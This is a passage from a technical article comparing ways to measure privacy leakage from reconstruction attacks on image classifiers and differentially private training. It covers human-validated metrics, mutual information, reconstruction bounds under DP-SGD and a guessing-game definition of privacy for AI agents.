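Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) tested these measures against human judgement in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*. They attacked 14 image classifiers on each of five datasets, mainly with the gradient-matching method from *Inverting Gradients*. Five people then judged each reconstruction in a sample.

For ordinary objects, the judges chose a category from a list of up to 20 or answered "none". For faces and dog breeds, they decided whether an original and a reconstruction showed the same person or breed. A majority vote determined whether an image counted as recognizable. Sun and colleagues then ranked the classifiers by how many of their reconstructions people recognized, and compared that ranking with the one from each automatic measure.

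They used Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which looks at every pair of classifiers:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-100, $\tau$ between the human judges' ranking and the metric's was 0.29 for SSIM, 0.40 for LPIPS and 0.56 for FID. If there are no ties, the SSIM ranking matched the judges' on which classifier leaked more in about 65% of pairs, and the FID ranking did in 78%. Random rankings would match in 50% of pairs on average.

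The table lists the correlations for all five datasets without their minus signs, which appear only because on some measures a lower score means a better reconstruction.

| Dataset | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
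| Imagenette (ten easy categories) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

FID led on CIFAR-100 but not on the other datasets, and it was almost useless on faces. Plain MSE did better than both SSIM and LPIPS on three of the five datasets, so a measure designed around perception is not automatically a better privacy measure.

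Average PSNR and average MSE can rank classifiers differently, even though each image's PSNR is calculated from its MSE. Suppose one classifier's two reconstructions have MSEs of 0.01 and 0.09, and another's both have MSEs of 0.04. The first classifier has the higher average MSE (0.05 against 0.04), which suggests it leaks less, but also the higher average PSNR (15.2 against 14.0 decibels), which suggests it leaks more.

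The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. With 14 classifiers, two unrelated rankings would have $|\tau| \geq 0.29$ about 15% of the time. The MSE results also look odd because they are identical to four decimal places on three datasets.

SemSim is Sun and colleagues' own measure. It is the distance between the features that a neural network extracts from the original and from the reconstruction. They trained the network on the judges' answers, using sets of three images: an original $x$, a recognizable reconstruction $x^+$ and an unrecognizable one $x^-$. The loss for each set is

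$$\max\{d(x, x^+) - d(x, x^-) + \alpha,\ 0\}$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\alpha$ is a margin, set to 1. If the distances are 0.8 and 1.5, the loss is 0.3, so training moves the recognizable reconstruction closer to the original and the other further away. Once the gap between them is at least 1, the loss is zero.

For each row of the table, Sun and colleagues trained SemSim on the other four datasets, and it still matched the judges best in every row. It also did well on three attacks left out of its training, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100. Another option is to test whether an ordinary classifier recognizes the reconstructions. A classifier with 82% accuracy on normal test images gave a correlation of 0.70, and one with 65% accuracy gave 0.50.

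SemSim needs human judges' answers for training, and Sun and colleagues warn that it may do worse on images very different from those it was trained on. It also learns only what the judges were asked. Someone who can tell that a picture shows a bedroom may not notice the prescription on the table. And a face that people can't recognize may still be clear enough for face-recognition software.

### What newer tests measure

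More recent work combines several measures. *DRAG* (2025), an attack that rebuilds images from a network's intermediate output, uses LPIPS, multi-scale SSIM, and the similarity between features from the DINO network instead of MSE and PSNR. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers still have no agreed measures for reconstruction attacks. They propose their own set, which also rewards diversity, since an attack that keeps producing the same good picture has recovered only one example. They also use large language models in place of human judges.

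*Unsafe2Safe* tests for specific kinds of leak. It measures face similarity, checks whether a model can still read text in the image, and asks a vision-language model to rate from 0 to 100 how well the anonymization removed sensitive details. These ratings are easier to obtain than human answers, but someone still has to check that the two agree.

Which pixels are scored matters as much as which measure is used, because a full-image score can be good even if the most important part of the image is missing, such as the ball in Pong. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a set of videos for testing privacy filters, therefore calculates SSIM and PSNR only inside the sensitive region. Citing the study by Sun and colleagues, it also reports how often a face detector misses a face it found in the original.

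*Privacy Preserving Semantic Communications in Wireless Edge Networks with Vision Language Models* (2026) scores the sensitive region and the full image separately. Compared with an older method, its image transmission method gave the intended recipient a slightly worse LPIPS on the full image but a much better one on the sensitive region. Within that region, the recipient's LPIPS was 48% lower than an eavesdropper's. The full-image score alone would not have shown the main result.

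### Repairs and their limits

Counting the records that an attacker recovers reveals the 1% that RMSE misses, but the share of records recovered can fall without anyone becoming safer. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a "defence" that discloses whether one particular person is in the dataset and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a dataset of 100 people, it exposes 1% of them. Adding 9,900 people reduces that share to 0.01%, but the same person is still fully exposed.

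Reporting the worst case prevents an average over many records from hiding a severe leak of one. The simplest worst-case measure is the smallest error on any record, but that error can be small by luck. If 1,000 values follow a normal distribution, guessing the mean every time will typically come within about 0.001 standard deviations of one of them. A small minimum error is therefore evidence of leakage only if it beats that baseline or the attack recovers the same person's record repeatedly.

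Aerni and colleagues add artificial records, called canaries, that resemble the most vulnerable real ones, and test the attack only on those. This takes much less computing than testing every record separately. The result is reliable only if the canaries are about as vulnerable as the most exposed person.

Attribute accuracy measures how well the attacker can infer one secret, such as whether a house is empty. Someone has to choose the attribute in advance, so a test for occupancy won't detect that the readings also reveal a medical device. The score also has to be compared with that of a blind guess, which is 50% under balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no attribute.

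Mutual information doesn't require choosing an attribute. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the private data $X$ from seeing the public output $Z$:

$$I(X;Z) = h(X) - h(X \mid Z)$$

The mutual information between $X$ and the shared data is zero only if the two are independent, and no attribute calculated from $X$ can leak more than this amount. In the smart-meter example with $z = 0.2y + 0.7$, mutual information is at its maximum, and changing 0.2 to 0.02 makes no difference. When the controller minimized mutual information instead of optimizing for flatness, it could reduce the occupancy attacker's accuracy to that of random guessing. That raised the electricity bill to more than $3 a day, over four times the normal cost.

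Mutual information counts all bits equally, however sensitive they are. A single bit leaked from a 1,000-bit record could be the result of an HIV test. Mutual information is also an average. Suppose a user is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. A system that reveals the exact place half the time and nothing otherwise leaks 5 bits on average. So does one that always narrows the possibilities to 32 places. Oya and colleagues recommend using entropy alongside the attacker's error rather than instead of it, partly because entropy doesn't account for distance. It is the same whether those 32 equally likely places are spread across a country or all on one street.

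Mutual information is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the probabilities of entire sequences of data. The follow-up smart-meter study trained an extra neural network to estimate these probabilities. A simpler method compares each reading only with the load at the same moment, but it can miss most of a leak. Suppose a meter reports every load exactly, but 15 minutes late. If successive loads were independent, each reading would contain no information about the current load, so the simpler method would find no leak. But the full sequence of readings would still reveal every load except the last.

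## Mathematical guarantees against reconstruction

Unlike a failed attack, a mathematical guarantee limits what any attacker can recover, even with a method nobody has invented yet. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, trained a neural network to reconstruct one of an image classifier's training images from the classifier's parameters. The attack worked on ordinary classifiers but failed on those trained with a reasonable level of differential privacy. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, attacked the noisy gradients instead of the finished model. At weak noise levels, their reconstruction error was orders of magnitude lower than that of the earlier attack. The earlier attack's failure therefore couldn't have ruled out success by an attacker who saw more and used a different method.

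A guarantee has limits too, because it rests on assumptions about the noise, the data and what the attacker already knows.

### One noisy number, released once or 25 times

Suppose a private value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.23$, the blind-guess error in the drone experiment. Its owner adds normal noise with standard deviation $\tau = 0.4$ and releases the result, $z$. An attacker who takes $z$ at face value has an RMSE of 0.4, which is worse than a blind guess. It is better to shrink $z$ towards the mean by multiplying it by

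$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2} = \frac{0.0529}{0.2129} \approx 0.25$$

The RMSE is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} \approx 0.20$$

No attacker can do better on average. The best estimate under squared error is the mean, as with a blind guess, and the mean given $z$ is $wz$. Even a neural network with unlimited computing power would have an RMSE of 0.20.

PP-MARL with noise also scored 0.20, but that score came from one attack against noise of unknown strength. The 0.20 here is the lowest error any attacker could achieve, and it corresponds to explaining 25% of the variance.

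If the owner releases the same value 25 times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the releases. Averaging cuts the standard deviation of the noise to $0.4/\sqrt{25} = 0.08$ and the best RMSE to about 0.076, and raises the variance explained to 89%. If the owner instead adds noise once and repeats the same noisy number, the best RMSE stays at 0.20.

The limit also depends on the data being normal. Shrinking gives the same RMSE for any distribution with the same mean and variance, so other data can only make the best attacker more accurate. Suppose the private value is either −0.23 or 0.23, with equal probability. After 25 releases, an attacker who guesses the value with the same sign as the average release is right 99.8% of the time, with an RMSE of about 0.02.

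### The attacker who knows every other record

Balle and colleagues study an informed attacker, who knows every training record except one. This attacker also has the trained model and the training algorithm, and may have side information about the missing record. Few real attackers know this much, but any limit on how well the informed attacker can reconstruct the record also applies to attackers who know less. Differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker.

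Balle and colleagues call a training method reconstruction robust if

$$\Pr\left[\ell(Z, R(\theta)) \le \eta\right] \le \gamma$$

for every attack $R$ and every set of other records. Here $Z$ is the missing record, drawn from a distribution that represents the attacker's prior knowledge, and $\theta$ is the trained model. The function $\ell$ measures the reconstruction error. The threshold $\eta$ sets how close a reconstruction must be to count as a success, and $\gamma$ is the highest probability of success. Rare full exposures therefore count as successes, however bad the attacker's other guesses are.

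The limit depends on $\kappa$, the success probability of the best blind guess. If training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, then

$$\gamma = \kappa e^{\varepsilon}$$

This is because swapping the missing record for an unrelated one makes any outcome at most $e^\varepsilon$ times less likely. After the swap, the model contains no information about the missing record, so the attacker can only guess, and succeeds with probability at most $\kappa$.

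If the secret has ten equally likely values, $\kappa$ is 10%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can be right at most 27% of the time. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 2.3, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker. PE-VDN's privacy budget of 2.90 is above that point.

An older result that Balle and colleagues cite gives a tighter limit for secrets with finitely many values. With ten equally likely values, it is

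$$\gamma = \frac{e^\varepsilon}{9 + e^\varepsilon}$$

This can't be improved, because a system that reports the true value with exactly this probability, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, satisfies the same privacy guarantee.

| $\varepsilon$ | Ten values, simple limit | Ten values, tighter limit | A million values, simple limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 15% | 0.0002% |
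| 1 | 27% | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 74% | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | none | 86% | 0.005% |
| 10 | none | 99.96% | 2.2% |

The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore protect one secret well and another hardly at all. The prior matters as much as the number of values. If 90% of people share one of the ten values, a blind guess of that value is right 90% of the time, and the simple formula gives no limit once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.11. The threshold for success also matters. If the values are the numbers 1 to 10, all equally likely, and being off by one counts as a success, one guess can cover three values, which raises $\kappa$ to 30%. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) warns that $\eta$ and $\gamma$ may be uninformative about privacy without this baseline.

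With many dimensions, $\kappa$ can be so small that even a large $\varepsilon$ prevents reconstruction. Suppose a record of 100 numbers is uniformly distributed in a ball of radius 1. A blind guess comes within 0.5 of it with probability at most $0.5^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. At $\varepsilon = 20$, an attacker's probability of coming that close is still at most about $4 \times 10^{-22}$. However, real photographs are far from uniformly distributed, and an attacker may have a short list of candidates.

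Balle and colleagues also proved a converse result, that a method must satisfy differential privacy if it sufficiently limits exact recovery for every possible pair of candidate records. Differential privacy thus corresponds to protection against an attacker who has already narrowed the missing record down to two candidates.

### Lower limits on squared error

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) sets limits on the mean squared error of a reconstruction instead of its probability of success. It treats the private record as an unknown quantity and the trained model as a noisy measurement of it, so standard results from statistics apply.

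Their first limit uses Rényi differential privacy, which restricts an average of the ratio between output probabilities rather than its largest value. In the version they use, if $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of models trained on two datasets that differ in one record, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}\right)^2\right] \le e^\varepsilon$$

For a private number in a range of width $M$, an unbiased attacker's error satisfies

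$$\text{MSE} \ge \frac{M^2}{4(e^\varepsilon - 1)}$$

With ages from 0 to 100 and $\varepsilon = 2$, the MSE is at least 391, so the RMSE is nearly 20 years.

An attacker is unbiased if their estimates average to the true value, whatever that value is. This definition excludes most sensible attackers. For example, someone who always guesses 50 is biased, because they guess 50 even when the victim is 20. But if ages in the population had a standard deviation of 15 years, always guessing the mean age would give an RMSE of 15 years, well below the supposed minimum.

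The second limit uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of different outputs change as the private value changes. An unbiased attacker's MSE is at least 1 divided by this quantity. For the noisy number, Fisher information is $1/\tau^2 = 6.25$, so the MSE is at least 0.16 and the RMSE at least 0.4. Yet the best attacker has an RMSE of 0.20. Shrinking makes the estimate biased, but it reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias:

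| Estimate | Variance | Average squared bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.160 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $0.25z$ | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.20 |

Shrinking helps less as independent releases accumulate, because their Fisher information adds up. After 25 releases, the lower limit on an unbiased estimator's RMSE is 0.08, close to the best possible RMSE of 0.076.

The Rényi limit is lower than the Fisher limit and can be very loose. If the private value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.4, then $\varepsilon$ is $1/0.16 = 6.25$. This gives a Rényi limit of about 0.022 on the RMSE, although an unbiased attacker can't get below 0.4.

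Guo and colleagues also proved versions of both limits that allow for bias, but using them requires knowing how the attacker's average estimate changes with the private value. Without that knowledge, no limit above zero can hold for each person separately. If the private value is age, for example, an attacker who always guesses 50 has no error on any 50-year-old. A limit therefore has to either restrict the attacker or average over the people the attacker might target.

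Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 99.95% accuracy and $\varepsilon = 2.49$ under the Rényi definition. The Rényi limit on the MSE was about 0.02 per pixel, while the Fisher limits were above 1 for every training image. They treated an MSE of 1 as perfect privacy. But Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, point out that pixels run from 0 to 1, so a plain grey picture has an MSE of at most 0.25. A Fisher limit above 1 therefore can't establish that an image is safe.

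Fisher information is still useful for ranking records by risk. In a test with very little noise, the images with the highest Fisher information were the ones that Balle and colleagues' attack could reconstruct. For some other images, the attack's error fell below the Fisher limit, which Guo and colleagues suggest was due to bias. A developer would have to keep the ranking secret because it depends on the private data.

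### Limits relative to a blind guess

Bourne and Allison average over the population, so they don't need to assume that the attacker is unbiased. They bound the ratio of the attacker's RMSE to the error of a blind guess, and the bound holds for any attack method, even if the attacker knows the exact distribution of the data.

The limit depends on how many bits of information about a record the training process reveals. For one normally distributed value and a leak of $I$ bits,

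$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sigma} \ge 2^{-I}$$

The noisy number leaks about 0.21 bits, which gives a ratio of 0.87 and an RMSE of 0.20. With 25 releases, the leak is 1.61 bits, the ratio is 0.33 and the RMSE is 0.076. These match the earlier figures because the limit is exact when all the distributions are normal.

For real training, Bourne and Allison calculate an upper limit on the leakage from the amount of noise and the probability that each step uses a given record, which a developer can do before training starts. They then use sample data to estimate how unpredictable the images are, with a safety margin for sampling error.

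On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the ratio was at least 0.513 at $\varepsilon = 16$, so no attacker could explain more than 74% of the variance in the pixels. The model's accuracy was 96.1%, one percentage point lower than without noise. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the minimum ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four datasets, so an attacker could explain at most 44% to 54% of the variance, depending on the dataset. Many researchers consider the privacy guarantees at these values of $\varepsilon$ weak or barely adequate.

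The true limits are probably stricter. Even when training leaks nothing, the method guarantees a ratio of only about 0.9 instead of 1. It also divides each image into blocks and assumes that all the leaked information could be about any one of them. In tests, the average error of a strong attack stayed above the limit, though the error for some images fell below it. Bourne and Allison acknowledge that the limit doesn't rule out more accurate reconstruction of particular records or groups.

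An important detail can also leak even when the average error is high. Suppose an image consists of 100 independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance. If $I$ bits leak, the ratio of reconstruction error to blind-guess error is at least $2^{-I/100}$. A four-digit number plate has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits. A leak of that size keeps the ratio at or above 91%, but could reveal the entire plate. Bourne and Allison's method lets a developer instead measure error on a chosen region or attribute, or in the features that LPIPS uses. On CelebA at $\varepsilon = 16$, the minimum ratio for LPIPS was 0.588.

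### Tighter limits for noisy gradient training

Hayes and colleagues derived a limit specifically for DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy. Like PE-VDN, DP-SGD caps the length of gradients at $C$ and adds normal noise, here with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Each step uses a random selection of training examples. The limit applies to an attacker who sees every noisy gradient and knows every training example except the one being reconstructed.

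Hayes and colleagues consider all the sets of outputs that would occur with probability at most $\kappa$ if the target's record had not been used. They then ask how likely such a set could become when the record is used. If every step uses every example, the answer has a simple form:

$$\gamma = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with repeated releases of a noisy number, the signal grows with the square root of the number of steps.

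With ten candidates and $\sqrt{T}/\sigma = 1$, the limit is $\Phi(-1.28 + 1) \approx 39\%$. Balle and colleagues' earlier method, based on Rényi differential privacy, gives 52% for the same training. When $\sqrt{T}/\sigma = 2$, the limits are 76% and 99%, respectively.

The next table applies the formula to different secrets, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The membership column gives an attacker's best accuracy in deciding whether a record was in the training data, when both answers are equally likely beforehand.

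| $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ | Membership (blind guess 50%) | Ten candidates (10%) | Four-digit number plate (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 55% | 16% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 68% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 84% | 76% | 4.3% |

Hayes and colleagues also built an attack that comes close to these limits. It compares each candidate's gradient with the noisy gradients and picks the candidate that matches best. With $\varepsilon = 4$, 100 steps and ten candidates, they varied the probability that each step used a given example. At 99%, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. At 1%, the limit was about 20% and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were the same in both cases, so they don't fully determine the risk of reconstruction.

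The attack relies heavily on knowing the other records. It subtracts their gradients before making the comparison, and without that step it failed completely when there were 128 other records. Real attackers who know less may therefore do much worse than these limits allow.

### Whether weaker noise is enough

Noise strong enough to hide membership can make a model much less useful. Hayes and colleagues adapted an existing image classifier to CIFAR-10 using 500 images, and its accuracy was 61.9% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 89.1% at $\varepsilon = 10$, compared with 93.9% without noise. Hiding membership may also be unnecessary, for example when everyone knows that a person uses a social network but the photographs they share there are private. Guo and colleagues make the same argument about location data, since knowing where someone's phone is may be harmful even though knowing that they have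 one is not.

Setting $\varepsilon = 10$ seems reasonable if the only secret is the number plate in a photograph, because even an attacker who knows everything else recovers the plate at most 4.3% of the time. But the same setting could let an attacker determine with 84% accuracy whether a person's data is in the dataset, which would reveal a diagnosis if the dataset contains only patients with a particular disease. It also offers little protection if the attacker has already narrowed the plate down to ten possibilities.

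Private attributes pose a similar problem, since many have only a few possible values. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note that $\varepsilon$ near 10 can in theory allow an attacker to infer an attribute with over 99% accuracy. The risk in many real systems is lower than this worst case, because $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe the noise only roughly. Kulynych and colleagues use the full trade-off curve $f$, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members for each rate of false alarms. An attacker who would succeed with probability $b$ by guessing blindly can succeed with probability at most $1 - f(b)$ after seeing the system's output. The same formula covers attribute inference, reconstruction and singling out a person's record.

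The paper applies it to state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with $\varepsilon = 10.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. In the worst case, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by 52 percentage points, compared with 73 and more than 99 points under two older methods. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the paper puts the increase at less than 0.001 points, which appears to be a mistake. Normally distributed noise with the same worst case would allow an increase of about 1 point, making the attacker about 100 times as likely to succeed.

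Tighter limits also let developers use less noise without accepting more risk. In one test, Kulynych and colleagues reduced the noise by about 20% at the same calculated risk, and a text classifier's accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

### Deciding what counts as reconstruction

These limits all compare an attacker with a blind guess, but a fixed baseline can hide a serious leak. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) imagine a dataset in which each image is equally likely to be the *Mona Lisa* or a photograph of a random citizen. Suppose an attack counts as successful if it produces any image in the dataset. With ten images, always guessing the *Mona Lisa* succeeds 99.9% of the time. An attacker who recovers a private photograph every time barely beats that baseline, so the comparison would show almost no leak.

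This problem arises when recovering any record counts as a success. Balle and colleagues' informed attacker has to recover one particular missing record, and guessing the *Mona Lisa* is correct only half the time. If the model also reveals citizens' photographs, the attacker can answer with those when they are available and with the *Mona Lisa* otherwise. That attacker is always correct, which is well above the baseline.

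Cohen and colleagues propose a definition called Narcissus resiliency, in which each attacker serves as their own baseline. The attacker sees the output of a system that used dataset $S$ and produces a reconstruction $z$. The test checks $z$ against both $S$ and a fresh dataset $T$ from the same distribution. The system is resilient if, for every attacker,

$$\Pr[z \text{ matches } S] \le e^\varepsilon \Pr[z \text{ matches } T] + \delta$$

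The *Mona Lisa* matches both datasets, $S$ and $T$, 99.9% of the time, so producing it is not evidence of a leak. A private photograph matches $S$ but almost never matches $T$, so an attacker who recovers one violates the condition. Differential privacy is a special case of this definition. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) also discusses the definition. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) uses a similar approach to obtain substantially tighter limits for differentially private systems.

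Cohen and colleagues also consider how to judge an attack on a particular model when nobody knows how its developer trained it. They compare the length of the attack program with the Kolmogorov complexity of the private text it outputs, which is the length of the shortest program that could produce the text without the model. They need this comparison because a program that already contains the text proves nothing by outputting it. Requiring the program to be shorter than the text isn't enough, since a repetitive text can be produced by a very short program, such as "print 34 a thousand times".

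Suppose no program shorter than 600 characters can produce a certain 1,000-character medical note. If a 50-character program with access to the model produces it, most of the information must have come from the model. The length of the shortest program that produces a text is its Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can compute exactly. Compressing the note gives only an upper bound on this length, so it can't prove that no shorter program exists.

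### Agents whose behaviour hides the secret

An agent can reveal a private fact in a way that RMSE cannot measure, because there is no numerical estimate to score. For an agent's visible behaviour, He and colleagues define privacy through a guessing game with two worlds that differ only in the user's private facts. An observer sees everything the agent does in one world, chosen at random, and guesses which world it is.

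The best possible observer is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event the observer could see. Suppose a shopping agent says that money is tight in 30% of sessions if its user has lost a pension and in 10% otherwise, and behaves identically in every other way. The distance is 0.2, so no observer can be right more than 60% of the time.

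This limit covers wording, searches and purchases together. A defence that checks only one can leave the others exposed. When He and colleagues trained the agent to hide private facts only in its search queries, the observer's advantage was 92.2, higher than the 80.9 measured with no defence. Training the agent to avoid naming sensitive facts left an advantage of 50.8, because it still hinted at them in vaguer language.

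The guarantee doesn't cover what the task must reveal. An agent that orders glucose test strips can't prevent the shop from inferring that someone in the household may have diabetes. He et al. therefore keep the details necessary for the task the same in both worlds and measure only avoidable leakage.

Repeated sessions give an observer more evidence, as repeated releases do for the noisy number. If the sessions are independent and the private fact stays the same, the distance after $n$ sessions satisfies

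$$\text{TV}_n \le \sqrt{2nh^2}, \qquad h^2 = 1 - \int \sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probability densities of what the observer sees in a single session in each world. With $h^2 = 0.001$, the observer's advantage is at most 4.5 after one session and 12.6 after eight. After 500 sessions, the formula no longer gives any limit.

In a test of the trained agent, the measured advantage rose from 4.5 in one session to 9.4 over eight. It would have reached 12.7 if it had grown with the square root of the number of sessions. But the simulated store assistant asked a scripted question, while a real one could ask follow-up questions based on the agent's earlier answers.
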